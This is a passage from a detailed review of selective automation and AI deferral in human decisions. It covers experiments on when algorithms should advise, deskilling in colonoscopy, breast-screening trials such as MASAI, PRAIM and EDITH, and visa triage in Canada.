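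They then gave 198 online participants 80 images that the algorithm would leave to people, chosen so that its best guess was right on exactly half. Each participant judged 20 images under each of four conditions, which differed in whether participants saw a message about the deferral and whether they saw the algorithm's guess. The table shows their accuracy. The last column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

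| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points when the guess was hidden. Bondi and colleagues think people concluded the image was hard and looked more carefully, though the researchers did not record how long anyone took.

Showing people the algorithm's guess lowered their accuracy because people and the algorithm tended to fail on the same images. When the guess was right, most people would have given the same answer without it, so it could help only a few. When the guess was wrong, people were right only about half the time without it and were easy to mislead. Showing them the guess without a notice lowered their accuracy on those images to 42%.

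The results differ from those of Jabbour and colleagues partly because the tasks differ. People judging a photograph had one question to answer, so when the algorithm abstained they got no output about the image. The clinicians had three questions, and when the algorithm abstained on one they still saw scores for the others. People also had to choose an answer for each photograph, whereas a clinician who forms no view on pneumonia will probably leave it untreated.

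The two studies also measured different things. All of Bondi and colleagues' participants had trained with the algorithm and knew it was in use, so the 58.4% is the accuracy of people who received no message about a particular image, not of people working without an algorithm. The experiment is good evidence that an office that hands over whole cases should say so and not show the algorithm's guess. It does not establish that people then decide as they would have without an algorithm, which Jabbour and colleagues tested.

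Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task. They gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. Both did better with the notice, but the guess affected them somewhat differently than it affected the other participants.

### How gaps affect the advice people still get

Abstention can also change how people treat the recommendations they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good. Participants picked one, read an AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

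One group got advice on every decision. The other group was told that the system would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and these participants saw the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had picked those two decisions at random, and all the advice in both groups was sound, so any difference between the groups could not come from better timing or better advice. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice under the same rule, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

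| Participants | Advice every time | Advice with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

"Experts" here means roughly the top quarter of participants by their own rating of their financial skills, and possibly few of them were professionals. Gaps made them more willing to take advice later. Everyone else became slightly less willing, and although that change was not statistically significant, the difference between the two effects was. How well people did on their first answers did not predict how they responded to the gaps, so their response depended on how good they believed they were.

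The gaps seem to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted advice, rather than caused a rise. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Experts whose advice had gaps accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later. These figures come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that weighing every recommendation against one's own opinion tires people who are sure of that opinion. Experts who got recommendations on only some cases reported about 20% less mental burden, while other participants reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised the experts' acceptance of recommendations by only 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference.

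The design allows another explanation. On the two decisions where one group saw no advice, the other group was advised to choose the alternative good option, even if they had already picked a good one. An expert who is told to swap one good answer for another may reasonably start to ignore the adviser. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who faced more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but with only 115 experts across both groups, their check could have missed a real effect.

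Accepting more advice is useful only if it leads to better decisions. It may have done so here, since an exploratory analysis found that gaps in the advice improved the experts' final answers relative to everyone else's. Staff who think highly of their own judgement might therefore make better decisions with selective advice, even on the cases where they still get recommendations. This benefit may not extend to staff who are unsure of themselves.

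### Advising only when it is likely to help

Withholding advice on random cases is useful for an experiment, but a real system would try to choose those cases well. Noti and Chen trained a model to make this choice for predictions about whether defendants would break the terms of their release. They compared it with four other ways of giving advice in an experiment where 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants.

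The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so a perfect predictor scores 1. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Predictions above 30% count as "high risk", so a false positive is a defendant rated high risk who did not break the terms, and a false negative is one rated low risk who did.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Advice adopted exactly | False positives | False negatives |
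|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than the person | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The trained model showed the estimate on 37% of predictions and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. People who got this selective advice did better than people who always got advice. They came close to the algorithm on this score and beat it on another that doesn't square the error. Advice given at random was no better than constant advice, so the gain came from the timing. The last row suggests that better timing could add much more, though it relies on the true outcomes, which would not be known in practice.

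People followed advice far more often when they did not always get it. Among participants who got advice at random, those who happened to get less also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people grow used to constant advice and stop noticing it. In the finance experiment, only participants who rated themselves as experts followed advice more when they did not always get it.

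The selective advice also changed which errors people made. If 300 of 1,000 defendants would break the terms, people given selective advice would wrongly rate 106 fewer defendants as high risk than people given constant advice, but would miss 29 more who go on to break the terms. That is an improvement unless a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and a court could well put that ratio higher or lower.

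Jabbour and colleagues also found more false negatives, but probably for a different reason. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who got perfectly timed advice had hardly more false negatives than people who got none, which suggests that the model's mistakes about when to advise caused the increase. Jabbour's clinicians had more false negatives even though the algorithm abstained at nearly the right times.

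Noti and Chen's procedure also prevents people from misinterpreting a lack of advice on the current case, because their first estimate becomes final if no advice comes. However, someone has to judge every case in full, so the system saves no time.

People who got selective advice also kept more of their own judgement. The algorithm never predicted zero risk for a defendant. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions, and they were more accurate on those than on average. People who always got advice learned to avoid zero almost entirely, but those who got selective advice from the trained model still predicted zero in 11.0% of cases.

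### The value of showing advice

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, state the choice more generally. For a case with facts x, they define the value of showing advice as

value(x) = P(person is wrong without advice | x) − P(person is wrong with advice | x)

They proved that, if a system can advise on only a limited share of cases, it should pick those where advice has the highest value and never show advice where its value is negative. This rule has the same form as Okati and colleagues' threshold rule for selective automation, but it compares an advised person with an unadvised one, instead of comparing a person with the algorithm.

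Nobody can observe how the same person would judge the same case both with and without advice, so the system learns from past cases that some people judged with advice and others without. This takes more data than a rule based on the algorithm's confidence, but confidence measures how hard a case is, not whether advice would improve the decision. In a set of past judgements about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. When a rule gave advice on the emails the algorithm was least certain about, accuracy fell as it advised on more of them. The learned rule reached about 81% accuracy when it could advise on up to 30% of emails.

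Giacchetta and colleagues then tried the rule on 545 people, who each classified 20 emails or 20 blurry photographs. The rule determined when some participants saw the algorithm's output, while others could ask for it on up to a limit of 6 or 14 items.

| | Photographs | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people asked for advice | 77% | 83% |
| Accuracy when the rule chose | 80% | 82% |
| Advice followed when people asked for it | 93% | 96% |
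| Advice followed when the rule chose | 91% | 85% |

The rule beat people's own choices on photographs but not on emails, where the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. People also followed advice about emails less often when they hadn't asked for it. If they had followed all the unrequested advice, their accuracy would have been 85%. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value information more when they have chosen it themselves. But people who ask for help are probably unsure of their answer, so they would be more likely to follow the advice even if it had come unrequested.

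Everyone in these two live studies received advice on some items but not others, so the studies compare two ways of choosing when to advise. The evidence that selective advice beats full advice on these tasks comes only from the past judgements.

### When people see a different mix of cases

The cases that selective automation leaves to people are usually harder, and positive cases may be more or less common among them than before.

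Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time when labelling the Serengeti photographs. Bondi and colleagues' participants were right 58% of the time, without a notice, on the images that the algorithm left to people. Most of this drop must come from the images themselves, and some may come from using different people, so it is not evidence that a run of hard images makes people worse at judging them. Testing that would require giving people the same hard images twice, once mixed with easy ones and once without them.

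The fact-checking experiment in the last section came closer, and its results matched its predictions for triage. But the participants switched between designs at random, so none of them worked through a long run of uncertain statements. The fatigue models described earlier cover long runs, but with simulated people.

Researchers know more about how people respond to changes in the share of positive cases. When a target is rare, people miss a larger share of the targets that do appear, and when it is common, they raise more false alarms. This prevalence effect matters for triage because routing can greatly change how common positive cases are among those people see. If 30 of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung and 100 of the 1,000 chest X-rays went to people, those 100 would include 11 to 14 of the collapsed lungs, at the rates Pesenti, Teso and colleagues found. Collapsed lungs would then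 be about four times as common in the X-rays people read as among all 1,000 patients.

For example, suppose a faint line on the image is eight times as common in patients with a collapsed lung as in patients without one. When 3% of patients have a collapsed lung, a patient with the line has a 20% chance of having one. When 13% do, the chance is 54%. A radiologist who is used to the 3% rate and doesn't know it has risen will keep treating the line as probably harmless, and will miss some patients with collapsed lungs.

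Routing can also make positives rarer among the cases people review. If software automatically blocks the most obvious frauds, investigators who read the remaining claims will see fewer frauds. They may come to expect none, and the remaining frauds are better disguised.

People should adjust to a new mix of cases. When positives become more common, they should say "yes" more often, and their false alarms will rise even though their decisions are as good as the evidence allows. But the sensitivity and specificity that a hospital measured on its old cases will no longer apply, and a routing rule built on them may send cases to the wrong place. As in the fact-checking example, the office can help by telling people the new proportion of positives. It should also measure their accuracy again once triage is running.

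### Loss of skill

People may also lose skills that they practise less. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots live on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so this was in effect selective advice, with the date determining which cases received it. Doctors used the software in about half of their examinations.

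The study compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, no less often than before, so they were probably missing mainly smaller or earlier growths.

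Nobody assigned patients at random to the period before or after the software arrived. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that trends over time, a different mix of patients or the season could also explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, and more of them were men.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without software, then with it, then without it again.

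| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three found more polyps at the end than at the start and three found fewer. With so few doctors the result is imprecise, and the odds that an experienced doctor finds a polyp could have fallen by up to about a quarter. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31%.

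Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in study design that may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Someone who expects a marker to appear on most days may search less actively on days without it, then return to searching actively once the software is gone for good. An eye-tracking study that both teams cite found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, which may matter because people who never relied on it would lose little when it was removed.

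If this explanation is right, triage is the riskier arrangement because people switch between covered and uncovered cases all day. In a more reassuring study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors whose hospital had introduced the software maintained their detection rate over three years in examinations without it. An editorial took this as a sign of *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

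The Polish study drew several letters. In one, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task may move their attention to other parts, such as getting a full view of the bowel wall. They do not consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without the software, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

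In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also noted that in many trials of colonoscopy software, the same doctors examine patients with and without it. If using the software makes them worse at examining patients without it, these trials exaggerate its benefit. A test of triage would have the same problem if it used the cases an office's algorithm doesn't cover to measure how well people decide alone. A fair baseline has to come from people who do not work with the algorithm, or from records made before the office adopted it.

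All of these doctors still examined every patient themselves, but under selective automation people get no practice on the kinds of case the algorithm takes. An experienced radiologist who stops reading clear scans has already read thousands of them. A trainee who joins after the change may never learn what a clear scan looks like, and would have trouble taking over those cases if the algorithm failed.

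## Trials and routine use in medicine

Simulations and experiments measure what people decide. A medical trial can also follow the patients for years and count the cases of disease that both the clinicians and the algorithm missed. The largest trials of triage are in breast screening.

### Double reading and interval cancers

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. This finds more cancers but doubles the labour, although the vast majority of scans are clear, as Yao and Chae (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. In Germany, if either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, both discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. British programmes send disagreements to arbitration by a third expert or a panel.

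In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) define an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these tumours were visible on the scan, and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers matter for judging triage because they include tumours that nobody flagged, which a count of cancers detected at screening leaves out.

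Four trials cover the main ways of using an algorithm here: PRAIM in Germany, MASAI in Sweden, EDITH in the UK and AITIC in Spain. The table lists their designs in order of how much human reading each removes. It uses an invented batch of 1,000 scans, 650 of them low-risk, and leaves out arbitration.

| Design | Radiologists per low-risk scan | Radiologists per high-risk scan | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
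| Standard double reading | 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Tags and alerts for radiologists (PRAIM) | 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| One reader or two, depending on risk (MASAI, one arm of EDITH) | 1 | 2 | 1,350 |
| Algorithm as second reader (another arm of EDITH) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk scans unread (AITIC) | 0 | 2 | 700 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### PRAIM: advice on the clear and the suspicious scans

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use software from the company Vara that gives advice only when its score is very low or very high, which is about 58% of cases.

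| Algorithm's assessment | Share of scans | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly normal | 56.7% | A "normal" tag in the worklist, before reading |
| Not confident | About 42% | Nothing |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | An alert marking the area, but only after judging the scan clear |

The alert comes after the radiologist's own reading, so it cannot influence that first judgement. The same was true of the advice in Noti and Chen's bail experiment. In the group that used the software, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert. The radiologists had judged 2,233 of these clear, so they saw the alert, and they changed their minds on 1,077. Those second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues think screening would otherwise have missed these 204, though the second radiologist might have caught some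 of them.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (uncertainty range 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

### What follows from letting radiologists choose

In PRAIM, which was not randomised, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the new software or their old viewer. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the new software. Some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the new software, then switched back to the old viewer for the rest. They did this because, for much of the study, the new viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer.

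This habit left the control group with a disproportionate share of the suspicious scans. When Eisemann and colleagues learned of it during the study, they changed their analysis to compare scans with the same tag and the same pair of radiologists. They gave most weight to pairs who used both viewers on similar scans. This correction changes the results substantially.

| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without it |
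|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Adjustment roughly doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. Several other statistical methods supported the result, and a test with a placebo in place of the software found almost no effect, as expected. But no method can adjust for unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. A radiologist who noticed something odd at first glance might have opened the scan in the viewer with the better zoom, which would put extra cancers in the control group and make the software look worse than it is. Other habits could have the opposite effect.

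Some radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully and missed tumours. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. The detection rates are unadjusted, though, and with so few cancers the gap could be due to chance or to differences between the radiologists.

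Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. This does not show that the tag saved time, because clear scans are quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not time the control group.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI trial randomised women, so nobody chose whose scans the AI would score. Gommers and colleagues report on 105,934 women who attended breast screening in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score on every scan and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

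*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that reading workload fell by 44% in MASAI. This is close to the 50% maximum possible from sending scans to one reader instead of two. The average fell from two readings per scan to about 1.12, so roughly one scan in eight still had a second reader.

| | Triage with AI support | Standard double reading |
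|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In both groups, which had equal specificity, about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which also found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. In that analysis, the cancer detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with the algorithm and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

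The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Its designers decided in advance that triage would pass if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with triage, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. Triage therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that triage prevents interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute fall as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a range from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 0.28.

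The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With triage this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

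Finding more cancers helps only if they would have caused harm later. Triage found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Without triage, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within about two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might be harder. Others might never have caused harm, so the women would have been treated unnecessarily after what doctors call overdiagnosis.

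The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with triage, 75 against 89, and fewer large ones, 38 against 48. PRAIM raises more concern, because ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. These abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Results from later screening rounds are needed to answer both questions.

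### MASAI does not isolate triage

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the algorithm never cleared a woman by itself. The trial removed the second reader from most scans and, at the same time, gave the remaining readers the algorithm's scores and marks. The higher detection rate almost certainly comes from the scores and marks, because removing a reader could help find tumours only indirectly, for instance by leaving radiologists less tired.

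To separate the two effects, a trial would need at least two more groups. One would use full advice, meaning double reading with scores and marks, and the other would use triage with the scores hidden from the radiologists. Full advice might find even more cancers than triage did, but it would lose the 44% saving. Hiding the scores would test whether a lone radiologist reads less carefully when shown a low score. MASAI had neither group, so its results support the whole package over double reading without AI but don't show whether triage is better than full advice.

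### Scans that nobody reads

CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* describes a Spanish trial designed to use selective automation. Radiologists would read only scans with a Transpara score above 7, and the algorithm would clear the rest alone.

The trial ran both methods on the same 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. In the usual method, two radiologists read every scan. The new method classed low-risk scans as normal and sent the others to two radiologists, who read them with the algorithm's support. Workload fell by 63.6%, according to the trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. The additional recalls were therefore about as likely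 to reveal a cancer as the usual ones.

The parallel double reading was a safeguard, because radiologists could still recall a woman whose scan the algorithm had cleared. It also allowed a direct check for missed cancers. Any tumour the radiologists found on a scan that the algorithm had classed as low-risk counted as a miss for the new method. The 15% gain is net of these misses. Cancers that both methods missed would appear only later, as interval cancers.

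PRAIM gives a much larger count of the cancers that automation could miss. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the algorithm had classed as normal. That is about one in 5,800 scans and 1.6% of all the cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%. Recalls would have been 15% lower, and human reading would have fallen by 56.7%.

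Finding those 20 cancers in the AI group took a lot of radiologists' time. At 39 seconds a reading, reading each of the 154,891 scans twice takes about 3,400 hours, or about 170 hours for each cancer found. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women, 95 for every cancer. A health service might find more cancers by spending that time on the suspicious scans, or by screening more women. But that would be no consolation to a woman whose tumour a radiologist would have seen, and a programme that makes this trade should tell the women it invites.

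The German calculation leaves out tumours that the radiologists missed too. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before, which the AITIC trial in Spain gives some reason to doubt. Leaving scans unread lowered recalls in the German calculation, but recalls rose in AITIC. This could be because cancers are more common among the remaining scans (the prevalence effect) or because radiologists had the algorithm's support.

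Yao and Chae describe a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian scans in which leaving low-risk scans to software could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study used tomosynthesis, which builds up the breast image in thin layers, and its population differed from PRAIM's, so readers cannot rank the two systems by comparing its 2.7% with PRAIM's 1.6%.

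### Skin lesions

Hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) have gone beyond trials of AI triage for skin cancer. A health worker photographs a suspicious mole or patch through a magnifying lens, and DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics, classifies it. Where a hospital lets DERM act alone, a patient whose lesion is classed as benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. In May 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, recommended DERM for three years on condition that hospitals gather more evidence, including on how accurate it is for black and brown skin.

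The breast screening results are a poor guide to how safe it is for DERM to clear lesions. A family doctor has usually been worried enough to refer DERM's patients urgently, so cancer is more common among them than among women at routine screening. They also have no follow-up scan two or three years later. If DERM wrongly clears a melanoma, the error is found only if the patient goes back to a doctor or the hospital finds it when reviewing a sample of cleared lesions.

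### Thresholds that need resetting

A trial tests one version of software that suppliers keep changing. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and replaced the underlying models three times.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian scans. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would see falls from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update was an improvement, but it shows that an upgrade can change how many cancers fall below the same cut-off.

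The scans can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores on 9,266 new cases had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold. A hospital using the old threshold would have had a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms from the one it had approved. The simulations of CoDoC described earlier had a similar problem at a new American centre.

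### EDITH and the British question

The UK has begun a trial, EDITH, that is large enough to narrow some of these uncertainties. The University of Cambridge announced on 23 November 2026 that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). It will extend to 30 sites and nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and last three years.

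*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), EDITH's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, describes three arms of equal size, though news reports tend to present the trial as a test of one idea. Women in the control arm get standard double reading. In the second arm, the algorithm replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed. The third arm uses triage, as in MASAI. One expert reads the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the algorithm's assessment visible, and scans with a very high score always go to arbitration.

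The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to an arm. Each centre uses one of several approved products, also chosen at random, so the results will not depend on a single supplier. If the software cannot read a scan, for example because of a breast implant, two people read it as usual. The analysis still counts that woman in her assigned arm, so it measures each design as a hospital would run it, including cases where the algorithm abstains.

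The researchers will treat a difference in detection of one cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They will do the main analysis at the end of the trial, before the interval cancers are known, and the final one after another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Each arm will have about 220,000 women, roughly four times as many as each arm of MASAI, which should about halve the statistical uncertainty. If interval cancers fell by the same 12% in EDITH, the uncertainty range would be roughly 24% lower to 2% higher, ignoring the effect of assigning whole days rather than individual women.

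In EDITH, a person will still read every scan and at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer, so the NHS cannot learn from the trial whether it is safe to leave low-risk scans unread. The researchers also plan to compare each AI arm with double reading, not with the other AI arm. If both succeed, the choice between them may depend on cost and workload.

The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents the doctors whose work would change, has cautiously welcomed the trial. In *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, the college's president, Katharine Halliday, praised the investment but warned that AI "carries major risks" and called expert clinical oversight essential. The college's response to the start of recruitment, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, is positive about the trial but warns that the software will not meet the immediate need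 for more radiologists. The timetable supports that warning, since ISRCTN gives November 2028 as the planned end of enrolment. The NHS is therefore unlikely to save much reading time as a result of this trial before 2029.

### What happens after the reading

A trial in a working health service can show that reading X-rays better or faster makes no difference to patients. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, reported on software that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, which is triage in the hospital sense. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS hospitals and included 558 patients with lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said the delay arose in the steps after the X-ray report, such as getting a scan appointment and a clinic slot.

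The software also created work: it disagreed with the radiologist on 30% of the X-rays, and experts carried out about 28,000 reviews of the discrepancies. A simulation that counted only the minutes saved on reading would have left this work out. An algorithm could also create work in breast screening if it reduces first readings but sends more scans to arbitration or more women to clinics. EDITH will therefore record arbitrations and recalls as part of the workload.

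Unlike the experiments, these trials test only whether triage is better than current practice, because their control groups have double reading by people. Agarwal and colleagues could also compare triage with full advice and full automation, because nobody's health depended on the fact-checkers' answers. A screening programme would have trouble justifying a group of women whose scans no one reads, even when the scans look suspicious.

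The closest evidence to a full-automation trial arm comes from Stockholm. Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an algorithm read the same women's scans, then calculated how different combinations would have performed. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, the algorithm was on par with double reading, both alone and when combined with one radiologist. Radiologists also read every scan, so no woman depended on the algorithm alone. But the result makes the lack of a direct comparison between triage and full automation more pressing, because if software could already match two radiologists in 2023, the human readings that triage keeps need to be justified.

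## Triage in government and insurance decisions, and when the law counts them as automated

By January 2022 an algorithm had sorted more than a million applications for Canadian visitor visas, according to the country's immigration department (IRCC, 2022). That is more than twice the number of women in PRAIM, but the department was running a visa service, not a trial, so the evidence is different. Official documents describe how an agency intends its system to work. Complaints and regulators' letters show some of the ways a system failed, and court rulings settle how the system is classified in law. None of these sources gives the share of decisions that were right.

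For visas, that share would be hard to find even with a careful audit, because refused applicants never get the chance to show whether they would have gone home on time. Bail records have the same gap for detained defendants.

### Canada: software approves and officers refuse

An application for a visitor visa raises questions of eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility is about the trip, such as whether the visitor can pay for it and will leave at the end, while admissibility is about security and criminal checks. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a tool that can determine eligibility for some applicants, and IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains the steps.

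| Step | Application the tool classes as routine | Any other application |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The tool approves it | An officer decides |
| Admissibility | An officer decides | An officer decides |
| Final decision | An officer, who can overturn the tool's approval | An officer |

The tool automates only one part of the decision, and only in some cases. It never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. Some of its rules come from officers and others from machine learning on past files, which estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar case. All are if-then rules that reviewers can read, but IRCC keeps them secret to prevent fraud. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives one example of a routine case, an applicant whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.

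The department began in 2018 with two models, for applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026). Other programmes automate more of the decision. For the electronic travel authorisation, which visa-exempt air travellers need, software can approve eligibility and admissibility and make the final decision without an officer.

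IRCC reports that the visitor-visa tool makes eligibility assessment 87% faster for simple files. The total saving depends on the share of files that are simple, which the 2022 briefing does not give. If half of all files were simple and every file used to take the same time, officers would save about 44% of their time on eligibility, and none on admissibility. The 87% figure measures only speed. To check accuracy, IRCC sends some of the files that the tool would approve to officers for a full review, but the briefing gives neither the percentage sent nor the results.

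The main outside evaluation is a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed it together with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments complete for such systems. The peer reviewers praised the decision-tree model for its transparency and suggested testing more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. But the record of IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) dates the peer review to 2018, before the directive that now governs these systems and four years before the model for the rest of the world.

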